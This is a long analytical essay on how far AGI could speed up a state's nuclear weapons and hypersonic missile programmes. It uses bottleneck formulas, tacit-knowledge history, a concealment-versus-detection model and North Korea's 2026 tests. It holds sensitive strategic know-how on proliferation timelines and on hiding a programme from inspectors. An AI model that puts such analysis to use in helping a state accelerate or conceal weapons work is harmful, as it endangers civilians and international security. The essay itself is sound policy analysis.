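If a government had AGI and enough chips to run thousands of copies, how much sooner that government could have a bomb, or a bigger arsenal, would depend on how its weapons programme's time is split between theory and calculation, and building plants and waiting for them to produce uranium.

History gives some reason to doubt that a lack of knowledge is the main obstacle. In *Foreign Affairs* in 2012, the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared older and newer nuclear weapons projects. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded, and those took about 17 years, even though the later projects had far better computers and a large public literature on nuclear physics. The comparison is not a clean test, because the later projects also had to get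 round export controls and inspections that hardly existed before 1970, and some of the governments behind them were badly run. But their other disadvantages outweighed whatever they gained from easier access to knowledge.

### Where the time goes

A programme has five broad stages, and AGI would help with some much more than others.

| Stage | What mainly holds it back | What AGI could add |
|---|---|---|
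| Knowledge (physics, calculation, design) | Expertise | Most of the work |
| Fissile material | Plants, equipment, power and time | Better planning and quicker repairs |
| Manufacture | Machinery and hands-on skill | Instructions and quality control |
| Testing | Sites, material and the political cost of a test | Better simulation, so perhaps fewer tests |
| Fitting to a missile | Expertise and flight trials | Calculation and analysis of the trials |

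Producing fissile material is the hardest stage to speed up. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes fissile material as the fundamental challenge in making nuclear weapons and points out that AI cannot produce it. A plant's output depends mostly on how much equipment it has and how long the equipment runs. Good advice from AGI might raise output somewhat by preventing breakdowns, but a government that wants twice as much uranium has to build roughly twice the plant.

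Bajema and Zarka also surveyed specialists, with between 20 and 42 answering each nuclear question. Most agreed that AI could help with simulation and design if it had good data. They expected smaller gains in manufacturing, and many doubted that 3D printing or robots would be much use for the most sensitive parts. The survey's overall conclusion was that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning it helps states with existing expertise and resources more than it helps beginners.

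These opinions concern the AI of 2025 and the five to ten years after it, and the study deliberately avoided speculative scenarios. Much of the specialists' doubt concerned problems such as invented answers and the lack of training data on secret work. A system that did most intellectual work as well as skilled people would have fewer of these problems, and could work some things out from basic physics without seeing secret documents. Bajema and Zarka allow that a model matching human knowledge in every field might start to advance science on its own. The survey is therefore weak evidence about how well AGI could design a weapon, but its finding about fissile material does not depend on how capable the AI is.

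### The bottleneck formula

A simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law, shows how much the slow stages matter:

T′ = T[(1 − f) + f/k]

Here T is the time the programme would take without AGI, and T′ is the time with AGI. f is the share of T spent on intellectual work, and k is the factor by which AGI speeds up that work.

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a programme that would need 10 years, with 40 per cent of the time going on intellectual work, and an AGI that does this work 10 times as fast:

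T′ = 10 × [0.6 + 0.4/10] = 6.4 years

A tenfold speed-up of intellectual work saves 3.6 years. Raising the speed-up, k, to a hundredfold saves only about four months more, and no value of k can bring the total below 6 years, because the physical work takes that long. Changing f, the share of time spent on intellectual work, has a much larger effect. If f were 70 per cent, the same tenfold speed-up would cut the programme to 3.7 years. People who disagree about how much AGI would speed up a nuclear weapons programme may therefore agree about how capable the AI will be, and disagree only about how much of the programme is intellectual work.

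f is probably larger than it looks, because a bad decision can slow physical work years later. Pakistan based its uranium programme on stolen plans, and the physicist Scott Kemp estimates that the resulting design took about six years to complete. Countries that developed simpler designs of their own took two years on average. An adviser who steered Pakistan away from the stolen plans might have saved years of factory work, even though all of that work would have been classed as engineering.

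AGI might also speed up the physical stages directly. Bajema and Zarka expect that AI could help a state find suppliers, obtain goods covertly and keep its machines running, and that AI combined with robots and 3D printing could shorten timelines further. If all this made physical work one and a half times as fast in the illustration, the 6 years of physical work would shrink to 4, and the whole programme would take 4.4 years. That would save 2 years, which is more than any further speed-up of the intellectual work could save.

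Whether AGI could realistically speed up a programme depends on what the state can buy. A robot that can replace a skilled machinist is much harder to smuggle than a file of model weights, and somebody has to maintain it. 3D printing caused similar alarm ten years ago, but so far it has helped would-be bomb-makers less than people feared. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* (2025), finds no evidence that it has made the spread of nuclear weapons more likely. Printing requires considerable skill and works poorly for large components, and some of the materials are already under export control.

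The formula also assumes that each stage starts only when the previous one ends. In practice stages overlap, and a government with a huge staff of AI planners could overlap them more, for example by preparing its factories while the enrichment plant is still being built. If the 6 years of physical work consisted of 4 years on one plant and 2 years on other facilities, building them at the same time would cut the minimum to 4 years. But overlap can also make AGI less useful. If the physicists already finish the weapon design while the programme is still waiting for uranium, finishing it sooner saves no time.

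### Can AI replace experience?

Hands-on skill is the hardest part of the programme to place in the formula. Much of the manufacturing and testing work belongs in f if AI can supply this skill, but that work remains slow if people can acquire the skill only through years of practice.

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that this kind of tacit knowledge is crucial to weapons development. They wrote that if all design work stopped and nobody trained a new generation of designers, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented, and anyone who wanted them later would have to do something closer to reinventing them than copying them.

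In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi illustrated the point with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists thought at first that producing the plutonium and enriched uranium would be the difficult part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller against joining Los Alamos, the laboratory set up to design the bomb, because he thought the work would not be hard enough. The laboratory eventually needed thousands of people, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. People who now say that fissile material is the only real obstacle may be making the same mistake.

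The historian Michael Dennis gives further examples in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013). The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still took four years to build its own, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers could read everything Los Alamos had written, but their first two tests still failed. Pakistan reportedly received a Chinese bomb design and enough uranium for two weapons in 1982, but they seem to have had little effect on how fast it built its own bomb.

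None of these cases shows the effect of tacit knowledge alone. The Soviet Union had to create an entire nuclear industry during its four years, and the Livermore designers failed partly because they were trying new ideas. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge probably won't stop a programme but will make it costlier, slower and more prone to early failure. He says the US laboratories take about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer. At the height of the Cold War, the country had only about 50 people at that level.

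Montgomery, a political scientist, applies the same scepticism to new technology in general. He divides its spread into four steps. A state gets access to a technology, puts it to use, rebuilds its existing systems around it, and then faces countermeasures from other states. Programmes can stall at any step. Factories may lack the right materials or staff, managers may resist changing a system they know, and foreign governments may sabotage the programme or tighten export controls.

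Montgomery's main example is the network run by A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans Khan had stolen in Europe were incomplete and inaccurate. They were for a design that its owner had already given up on, and they did not explain the engineers' choices. Khan's customers lost time trying to make the equipment work, even though buying it looked like the easiest possible way to acquire the means to make a bomb. Because they all used the same parts, Western intelligence agencies learned what to look for and eventually shut the network down. Montgomery concludes that the sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons overall, and he expects the net effect of AI to be small.

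North Korea did better than Khan's other customers. It chose a better design and quickly learned to make the parts at home, probably by 2009. Montgomery points out that its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward. But he accepts that the enrichment technology has since added to the stockpile. A state that already has engineers and factories can benefit from outside help that a less experienced state could not use, which is a reason to expect AGI to help North Korea more than Montgomery's average case implies.

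Other writers expect AI to replace much of the missing experience. European Leadership Network's *The fast and the deadly* (2024) warned that AI could help people learn how to produce fissile material. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, think that in the worst case leading AI systems could rival a whole weapons design team within a few years. Companies have no commercial reason to build an AI for designing warheads, but the models they do have reason to build, which excel at mathematics, programming and science in general, could do weapons work without special training.

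Allison and Herzog also reply to Montgomery that his examples are specialised hardware introduced to countries where nobody knew how to use it. They argue that general-purpose AI is already everywhere, so a government can recruit people who have used it for years. They compare this to Ukraine, whose drone-racing hobbyists became the core of its military drone force.

Blueprints like Khan's contain only explicit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi, in a passage quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, define as whatever people can put into words or symbols and so store in documents or computer files. AGI could also answer an engineer's questions about a faulty machine. The engineer could describe the fault, send measurements and get a list of likely causes. This would not turn a novice into a craftsman, but it could shorten the trial and error that Dennis describes. Dennis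 also notes that, over time, equipment tends to take over work that once required skill. Biologists, for example, once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA reliably, and now they buy a machine that does it.

So the sceptics are probably right that AGI can't replace manual skill, but they probably underestimate its ability to learn judgement. A weapons designer spends most of ten years' training learning to predict the effects of small changes. This is intellectual work, and AGI should be able to learn it if it has enough test results. Welding, machining and assembly still require people with practice. A country with no nuclear industry would be short of such people, but North Korea has had them for decades.

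### Hiding a programme

How much warning other governments get matters more to them than how long a programme takes. If a state needs six years but keeps its work secret for five, they have only one year to respond. If AGI helped another state finish in three years but inspectors found the programme immediately, other governments would have all three years to respond.

Allison and Herzog's paper is mostly about this contest between hiding and finding. They describe it with what they call the Relative Advantage Index:

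RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) is how well states can conceal a weapons programme t years after 2025, and D(t) is how well inspectors and intelligence agencies can detect one. A negative index means detection has the advantage. Allison and Herzog start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30.

Concealment improves smoothly along an S-shaped curve, with g setting the pace:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

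P grows quickly at first and slows as it approaches a ceiling of 120, which represents physical and material limits that no AI can remove. Detection improves in steps, because governments have usually invested in it only after a shock. For example, inspectors gained wider powers after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991, and the exposure of Khan's network led to closer tracking of trade and shipping. In the basic version of the model, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by another 4 in year 7.

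The next formula converts the index into the chance that outsiders discover a secret programme:

chance of discovery = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

The paper also prints a version with a sign reversed, but this one fits its explanation and results. Even the best-hidden programme has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered. The chance rises steeply, from 12 per cent when concealment is 10 points ahead of detection to 98 per cent when detection is 10 points ahead.

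Allison and Herzog then assume that a state somewhere in the world attempts a secret nuclear breakout once every 20 years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year. They get this rate by giving each of about ten technically advanced members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a yearly chance of 0.5 per cent. This overall rate is close to the rate at which new secret programmes have been discovered since 1991. Multiplying it by the chance that an attempt escapes discovery, and summing over ten years, gives R(10), the expected number of undiscovered attempts. The chance of at least one such attempt is 1 − e^(−R(10)).

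The model covers three rates of AI progress. In "Limited AI", AI models level off at about the standard of a capable graduate student, and concealment doubles roughly every three years at first. In "Disruptive AI", it doubles about every 25 months, the time between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months, which is how fast some AI abilities were growing in 2025.

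They also test two changes to each scenario. In the "moonshot", detection improves earlier and by more, with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In "opportunism", more states attempt a breakout as concealment gets far ahead of detection, making attempts up to four times as frequent. The percentages below are the chance of at least one undiscovered attempt in ten years.

| Scenario | Concealment overtakes detection after | Basic version | Moonshot | Opportunism | Both |
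|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 6.3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that better detection can contain the danger if AI improves at a moderate pace, but not if it improves very fast. For very fast improvement, they favour export controls, limits on access to model weights, and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. Shaw, Herzog and Potter have since argued in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI companies' decisions about releasing models can directly affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

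But Allison and Herzog assumed the values of the indices, which have no unit of measurement. Because the discovery curve works like a switch, simple arithmetic reproduces the basic results. Once concealment is ahead, undiscovered attempts accumulate at 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045, a year. In Limited AI, concealment is ahead for 3.7 of the ten years, and 3.7 × 0.045 is 0.17, the R(10) they report. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when concealment overtakes detection, which follows from the starting values, growth rates and steps they chose. They are open about this and describe the index as a way to structure the discussion, not a forecast.

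The growth rates are the hardest of these choices to defend. A seven-month doubling time may be reasonable for some of AI's abilities. Allison and Herzog apply it directly to concealment, but an AI that is twice as good at engineering does not make an enrichment plant twice as hard to find. The moonshot's failure against Transformative AI also follows from the assumptions, since detection stops at 82 points in that version and concealment can rise to 120. At the fastest growth rate, concealment passes 82 after two years.

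They say that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 per cent.

The model also has no term for how long a bomb takes to build, and an "undiscovered attempt" may not produce one. Its most useful result may be that the highest figure in the table, 76 per cent, comes from assuming that more states will try for a bomb once they think they won't be caught. If that assumption is right, a security guarantee that keeps a worried country from trying could do more good than a better satellite.

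Evidence from outside the model is mixed. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, interviewed 32 experts and concluded that new technology undermines confidence in finding secret weapons programmes. Governments have also been slow to use AI for detection, which supports Allison and Herzog's view that detection improves in occasional steps. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* criticises the treaty's members for again neglecting AI-driven monitoring at their 2025 meeting. Montgomery cites an early attempt in which a machine-learning system that searched news articles for signs of nuclear programmes missed cases the researchers already knew about.

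AGI would most speed up the work that outsiders can already seldom see, such as theory and design, which can be done in an ordinary office. Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because producing it requires large plants that use power and give off heat. Montgomery notes that a plant full of 3D-printed machines would be as warm as any other. Heat probably helped analysts find North Korea's Kangson site, and AI can search satellite images and trade records for signs of such plants much faster than people can. AGI would probably help a state hide its purchases and its final work on the weapon more than it would help hide the plant.

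### A first bomb and a larger arsenal

AGI could plausibly save several years for a state that starts from nothing, mostly by preventing mistakes. The state would still need years to build plants and produce fissile material, and outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing.

The danger is greater when a state already has a stock of highly enriched uranium, as Iran did in 2025. Much of the slow physical work is already done, and a larger share of the remaining work depends on expertise. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that such a state is one year from a weapon and that 80 per cent of the remaining work is intellectual. Doing that part ten times faster would cut the year to about three and a half months. This saves much less time than in the ten-year example, but the speed-up would come after the most visible stage, when other governments have the least time to agree on a response.

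Even then, the state would have a warhead but not yet a deterrent. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear policy specialist whom Russia Matters quoted in 2026, says nuclear weapons do not deter much until a country can deliver them and protect them from attack. He thinks the war with Iran has increased the country's desire for a bomb but set back its programme. An AGI cannot rebuild damaged plants, and shortening the last few months of work is of little value to a government that has lost the facilities it needs to reach that stage.

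North Korea has long since passed this point. For a country that already has working designs, the number of new warheads each year is roughly:

new warheads per year = fissile material produced per year ÷ material in each warhead

AGI would have a limited effect on the number of warheads produced. If better maintenance and planning raised the output of existing plants by a tenth, a programme adding 15 to 20 warheads a year would add about two more. North Korea gets much more than that from building a new enrichment plant.

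Better designs could get more out of the same material, and AGI might contribute more here. But Bajema and Zarka expect AI to be of limited use both to advanced nuclear states, which have already refined their designs, and to states that lack access to secret data. North Korea falls between these two groups, with working weapons it could still improve but few test results of its own.

Those results matter because simulations are only as accurate as the data behind them. Dennis cites research showing that 10 to 30 per cent of all US nuclear tests served to check the accuracy of the designers' computer programs rather than to try out a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25 per cent of the prediction. An AGI could probably learn more from North Korea's six tests than the country's scientists have, but it could not predict how a very different warhead would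 behave as confidently as it could with data from many more tests.

AGI could therefore matter more for the reliability and variety of North Korea's warheads than for their number. It might find weaknesses in existing designs, improve quality control, or help adapt a warhead to a new missile with fewer tests. Fewer tests would also benefit North Korea politically, because a nuclear test is hard to hide and would probably anger China as well as the United States. The organisation that monitors the test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes. If Kim could improve his weapons without testing, other governments would lose a clear warning. But he would be relying on untested warheads, and a ruler who counts on them for his survival may want better proof than a simulation.

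## Hypersonic and other delivery systems

A government that already has warheads may gain more from using AGI on missiles. Missiles need no fissile material, and a government can test them far more often than nuclear weapons. North Korea's last nuclear test was in 2017, but *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) reports 16 ballistic missile launches in 2026 up to 12 October, compared with six in all of 2025. Each flight produces data that an AI could study. Premise 2, the claim that AGI would greatly speed up weapons work, therefore starts out more plausible for missiles than for uranium.

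### What makes a weapon hypersonic

A ballistic missile burns its engines for the first few minutes, then its warhead coasts along an arc and falls towards the target. On a long flight, most of that arc is above the atmosphere. A hypersonic glide vehicle is also launched by a rocket, but it re-enters the upper atmosphere early and glides the rest of the way without an engine, turning as it goes. A hypersonic cruise missile flies within the atmosphere the whole way, powered throughout by an engine that takes in air.

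Hypersonic speed, which begins at roughly 1.7 kilometres a second, is not new. The German V-2 rocket came close to it in 1944, and a warhead from an intercontinental missile comes down at about 7 kilometres a second. The newer weapons manoeuvre for much of their flight. They also follow a lower path, so ground-based radars detect them later.

A ground radar cannot see past the curve of the Earth, so the distance at which it can first detect a missile depends on the missile's height:

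distance ≈ √(2 × Earth's radius × height)

Because the Earth is curved, a radar could detect a warhead 1,000 kilometres up from about 3,600 kilometres away, but a glider at 40 kilometres only from about 700. At 2 kilometres a second, the glider would cover that distance in six minutes. Once an ordinary missile's engines stop, defenders can soon work out where its warhead will land, but a glider may be able to reach any of several cities until late in its flight.

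However, air slows a glider and heats it for many minutes, and every turn reduces its speed and range. In a 2020 article in *Science & Global Security*, the physicists Cameron Tracy and David Wright modelled an American glider and found that it would take longer to cross an intercontinental distance than a ballistic missile on a flattened path. They also found that existing satellites could detect its heat for most of the flight. They called such weapons evolutionary rather than revolutionary.

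The US Congressional Budget Office reached a similar view in 2023. It estimated that hypersonic missiles would cost about a third more than ballistic missiles of the same range fitted with manoeuvrable warheads. It thought they would be more likely to get through only if the enemy had very effective long-range defences. Some of those defences work only above the atmosphere, and a hypersonic glider flies too low for them to intercept.

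The term "hypersonic" is also used loosely. Russia applies it to the Kinzhal, which most Western analysts consider a ballistic missile fired from an aircraft. Ukraine shot one down with an American Patriot system in May 2023. A government that announces a hypersonic missile may mean a true glider, or it may mean something much easier to build, a ballistic missile whose warhead can steer a little near the end of its flight.

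### AI in the missile and AI in the laboratory

One way AI can contribute to a missile is as a small onboard program, like the one in an attack drone, perhaps to recognise a target or choose when to turn. Missiles can also manoeuvre without AI. The US Army's Pershing II, deployed in 1983, had a warhead that steered itself towards its target.

AI can also do research months or years before launch, by running calculations, comparing designs and finding out why a test failed. Premise 2 concerns only this research, whereas headlines about "AI missiles" are usually about software on board the missile. AI could shorten the development of a missile that has no AI on board, and having AI on board doesn't mean a missile was developed faster.

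The research gains are easiest to see in simulation. A detailed simulation of one vehicle at hypersonic speed can take thousands of processor hours. Engineers can train an AI model on a set of these simulations to estimate results for new shapes. *Pareto-Optimal Hypersonic Vehicle Design with Canonical-Coordinate Neural Operator Surrogates* (2026) reports that such models give their main results in a fraction of a second, so designers can compare hundreds of shapes instead of a few. But the models were least reliable on peak heating, and the paper advises against using those estimates as a design goal. This is a serious limitation because heat is one of the main things that can destroy a hypersonic vehicle.

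An AGI might build better computer models, but engineers would still have to check them against physical tests. A wind tunnel can reproduce only some flight conditions, often for a few seconds or less, and only a flight test shows how heat, vibration, guidance and structure behave together. Heat-resistant materials have to survive in a furnace as well as in simulation, and a factory then has to make them consistently.

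The best public evidence of time saved comes from the United States. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* describes a cone-shaped vehicle that can measure the heat and vibration a nuclear warhead would encounter on its way to a target. American weapons laboratories used AI to design the vehicle's internal structure and 3D-printed its metal body in under six days. They designed, built and tested several versions between October 2025 and March 2026, which Sandia says would normally take about two years.

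Five months instead of 24 is a little under five times as fast. The NNSA (2026), which runs the programme, says "seven times faster" and 15 times cheaper, but does not explain why its speed figure is higher. Neither figure separates the contribution of AI from that of 3D printing. The vehicle was a demonstration that the laboratories did not intend to put into production. In the May flight tests, they dropped it from 32,000 feet. Even without air resistance, an object falling from that height would reach only about 1.3 times the speed of sound, so these tests could not show whether the design would survive hypersonic flight.

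The laboratories also still use rocket tests. *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* (Vigil, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Sandia used a rocket flight to measure real re-entry vibration for the first new American nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Sandia's engineers wanted this measurement even though they had some of the world's best computers and decades of earlier flight data.

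The slow progress of the main American hypersonic programmes is weak evidence that AI would not speed up development, because most of them were not making full use of older digital tools. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found in 2024 that four of six offensive hypersonic projects had not adopted leading practices for digital engineering, such as building a detailed virtual copy of the weapon. GAO expected those tools to speed up prototyping.

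US hypersonic programmes show how much depends on flight tests. The Army's Dark Eagle will not have produced enough test data for the Pentagon to judge its effectiveness until early 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Test Office Needs More Data On New Hypersonic Missile* (2026). The Air Force said in 2023, after a run of disappointing tests, that it did not plan to buy its air-launched glider. It has since changed its mind, and Harper (2026), in *Air Force launches next phase of hypersonic missile program*, reports a $694 million production contract in October. For a new hypersonic cruise missile, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA is counting on engines, advanced materials and faster testing (TechRadar, *The Pentagon's next missile could fly beyond Mach 5*), two of which are largely physical problems.

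There is even less evidence from China, which does not appear to have published comparable figures for time saved by AI in a hypersonic programme. China paraded its DF-17 glider in October 2019, and Russia declared its Avangard glider operational that December. Both countries developed these gliders before today's AI models existed, with money, test facilities and many test flights.

AGI would probably shorten the time between North Korea's missile test flights. Engineers who now spend months working out why a missile broke up might have a good list of possible causes in days, and could fly a corrected version sooner. In the bottleneck formula, the share of time spent on intellectual work is probably larger for developing a missile than for enriching uranium. AGI could plausibly save a few years on a long-range glider. A fivefold speed-up like Sandia's is less plausible, because Sandia relied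 on two of the NNSA's leading supercomputers, an advanced metal printer and laboratories with long experience of warheads.

### What North Korea has flown

North Korea announced its first hypersonic test, of a glider called the Hwasong-8, in September 2021. South Korea's military judged that the weapon was at an early stage and would need considerable time before deployment. North Korea tested a different, cone-shaped warhead twice in January 2022. After the first of those tests, South Korea's defence ministry said the North was exaggerating and had fired a ballistic missile with a manoeuvrable warhead. In April 2024 and January 2025, North Korea tested gliders on a solid-fuel, intermediate-range missile. By January 2026 it was also firing a shorter-range missile, the Hwasong-11 Ma, that it calls hypersonic.

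North Korea fired two missiles, three hours apart, on 20 September 2026. ABC News' *North Korea touts new weapons system described as hypersonic* (2026) describes state media photographs of Kim Jong Un in front of a screen showing a speed of 2,146 metres a second, an altitude of 35.8 kilometres and a range of 908.2 kilometres. That speed would qualify as hypersonic. But South Korea's military measured flights of only about 450 and 600 kilometres, and its spokesperson said the North's claims "cannot be 100% trusted". Some experts also doubt that North Korea's earlier hypersonic weapons consistently reached their announced speeds.

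The launch that drew the most attention came early on 3 October, from the Wonsan area on the east coast. New Vision's *North Korea's Kim oversaw launch of missile that uses AI* (2026) reports that Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, said the missile used AI and could change course at low altitude, leaving "no way to avoid" an attack. She also said South Korea and Japan had failed to track it. Experts thought it might be the Hwasong-16 Na, the intermediate-range missile from the 2024 test, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's Kim oversees hypersonic missile launch, calls for bolstering war deterrent* (2026).

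State media said the missile hit a target 1,000 kilometres away. South Korea's military said it flew more than 700 kilometres, and Japan estimated about 680. The two Koreas have disagreed in this way before:

| Date of test | Distance North Korea claimed | Distance South Korea measured |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2022 | 1,000 km | Over 700 km |
| 2 April 2024 | 1,000 km | About 600 km |
| 6 January 2025 | 1,500 km | About 1,100 km |
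| 20 September 2026 | 908 km | About 450 and 600 km |
| 3 October 2026 | 1,000 km | Over 700 km |

The simplest explanation is that North Korea exaggerated, as it has a record of doing. But Kim Yo Jong's account is possible, because a missile that flies low and away from South Korea can drop below a radar's horizon before it lands, and the radar operators would then record too short a flight. Japan's similar figure is some evidence against her account, but Japanese radars also have a horizon, and Japan and South Korea share missile data through the United States.

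North Korea published the target's coordinates to a precision of about 30 centimetres. Hong Min, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, told AFP that this was a sign of confidence, but publishing precise coordinates does not prove that the weapon hit them. Satellite or ship tracking data might show whether it did, but the governments that have such data have not released it.

South Korea's defence ministry rejected the claim that nothing could stop the missile, saying the launch was "well within the detection and interception capabilities" of South Korean and American forces. Nobody tried to intercept it, so the ministry's claim is also untested, and the government has good reason to reassure its public. Other analysts took the launch more seriously. Panda (2026) writes in *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses* that the weapon is apparently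 North Korea's most significant new strategic system since it revealed the Hwasong-20 intercontinental missile in 2025, and may give the country another way to manoeuvre past missile defences.

South Korean specialists were less impressed by the AI claim than by the missile. Hong Sung-pyo, of the Korea Institute for Military Affairs in Seoul, said that AI in ballistic missiles and drones is not unusual in itself, that North Korean missile technology still trails that of the leading powers, and that it was too early to judge what the weapon could do, according to the Hungarian newspaper report *Hiperszonikus rakétával kísérletezett Észak-Korea, a mesterséges intelligenciát is bevetették* (Népszava, 2026). North Korea had already announced a test of AI guidance on a short-range cruise missile in May, according to Newswav's *North Korea claims it has tested AI guided missiles and rockets*.

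Photographs and radar tracks cannot show whether a trained AI model or an ordinary guidance program steered a missile. Even if the missile did carry AI, that would not be evidence that AI had helped to develop it.

Kim returned to the subject at a drone exhibition at the end of October, where he said the use of high-level AI in unmanned weapons should be a top priority, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). EconoTimes' *Kim Urges Drone Superiority and AI in North Korean Military Modernization* (2026) adds that he called for faster development of unmanned aircraft. The speech shows that AI has the leader's attention, which affects funding and staffing in North Korea, but he was talking about AI aboard drones. Two weeks later, Kang Shin-chul, by then South Korea's defence minister, told lawmakers that the South still had the stronger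 conventional forces but that the North was closing the gap in science and technology, according to Park's *ROK military has upper hand but North Korea is closing gap* (2026).

### What better delivery would change

North Korea can already hit South Korea and Japan with ordinary missiles, and much of greater Seoul is within range of its artillery, so a faster or more agile missile would not expose these places to attack for the first time. Premise 3, that the new weapons would change what the state can do to others, therefore depends on three narrower gains. A hypersonic weapon would help much more with some of these than with others.

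| Aim | What a hypersonic weapon adds | Plainer route | Main limit on the plainer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past missile defences | A lower path and late turns | More missiles at once, with decoys, rockets and drones | Launchers, missiles and warheads |
| Surviving an attack | Very little | Solid fuel, mobile launchers, tunnels, submarines | Bases, maintenance and the skill to stay hidden |
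| Reaching the United States reliably | Little at first, and a harder flight | Ordinary intercontinental missiles, tested at full range | The political risk of a full-range test |

The case for hypersonic weapons is strongest against missile defences, and even the United States has felt the need for them. Peck (2026), in *DARPA developing hypersonic cruise missile to evade enemy air defenses*, says the project arose from the Pentagon's concern that its own missiles are vulnerable. For North Korea, the alternative is to fire more missiles. If a defence stops each missile with probability p, and a state fires n of them, then:

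chance that at least one gets through = 1 − pⁿ

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a defence stops 90 per cent of ordinary missiles but only 70 per cent of hypersonic ones. One hypersonic missile then has a 30 per cent chance of getting through, nearly the same as the 34 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one of four ordinary missiles does. It also uses one nuclear warhead instead of four, which matters for a country with perhaps 60. But if the defence stops only half of the ordinary missiles, there is a 75 per cent chance that at least one of two gets through, and much less reason to build anything more complicated.

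The formula holds only if each interception succeeds or fails independently. In practice, one flaw in a defence could let a whole salvo through, which favours the attacker whatever type of weapon it fires.

North Korea is already pursuing simpler options. Yi lists heavier warheads, large guided rockets, and cruise missile tests on seven occasions up to 14 October, some from warships. Cheap rockets and drones can use up interceptors without carrying nuclear warheads, and missiles that arrive from several directions at once are harder to stop than the same number from one direction. AGI could help plan such an attack or raise the share of missiles that work. South Korean and American forces could also use it to improve tracking and decide which missiles to engage first.

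A hypersonic missile sitting on its launcher is no harder to destroy than any other missile. If Kim worries that an enemy might destroy his arsenal on the ground, he needs weapons that are hard to find and quick to fire. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in March he watched a test of an upgraded solid-fuel engine for missiles that could reach the United States, though some experts suspected exaggeration. Solid fuel lets crews keep a missile ready and fire it soon after it leaves a tunnel. More solid-fuel missiles on mobile launchers would bring North Korea closer to a second-strike capability than a better hypersonic glider would.

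Ships add limited protection. The destroyer Kang Kon capsized at its launch ceremony in May 2025, and North Korea did not test the ship's missiles until July 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update* (2026) suggests that the navy may struggle to build the support facilities its new destroyers need. Surface ships are also easy to find. Submarines are harder to find, but only if they are quiet and can stay at sea. On 14 October North Korea said it had fired two types of cruise missile from a submarine, but outsiders have not confirmed what launched them. AGI could help with submarine design, but crews would still need years of practice, and enemies would be using AI to search satellite images and sonar recordings for the submarines and launchers.

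The third aim is to reach the United States, but experts told Yi's newspaper that North Korea has still not demonstrated a reliable ability to strike the US mainland. The October missile does not change that, because its range is intermediate. It might one day make American bases in Japan and on Guam harder to defend, which would matter in a war because reinforcements for South Korea would pass through them.

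An intercontinental glider would be much harder to build than an ordinary warhead because it would have to withstand heat for far longer. North Korea would do better to find out whether the warheads on its existing missiles survive re-entry at full range. AGI could improve the odds of success and help engineers learn more from each flight. But Kim can find out for certain only by firing a missile thousands of kilometres across the Pacific, and he could do that without AGI.

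A reliable ordinary intercontinental missile would also help Kim Jong Un more politically than a manoeuvrable missile of shorter range. An American president who believed North Korea could destroy an American city might hesitate to defend Seoul, and South Koreans might begin to doubt the American promise to defend them before any war started. North Korea's existing missiles have already raised that doubt to some degree. If AGI helped North Korea turn ten or fewer unproven intercontinental missiles into several dozen reliable ones, that would change what it can threaten far more than a new glider aimed at targets it can already hit.

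## Whether weak accountability makes the danger greater

Kim Jong Un can order a missile test over the Pacific, or a nuclear strike, without asking a parliament, a court or a rival in his party. According to Premise 4, this makes new weapons more dangerous in his hands than in those of a leader whom others can stop or punish. The premise combines three claims: unaccountable rulers want nuclear weapons more than other leaders do, build them more easily, and are more likely to use them or threaten to. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good. The evidence on the second mostly contradicts it, and the evidence on the third is too limited to settle it.

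### Wanting the bomb

For years, statistical studies found that democracies and dictatorships sought nuclear weapons at about the same rate. Way and Weeks argued in *Making It Personal* (2014) that these studies had lumped together very different dictatorships. A ruling party or a military junta can remove its leader, as the Soviet leadership removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, but hardly anyone in a personalist regime has the power to do so.

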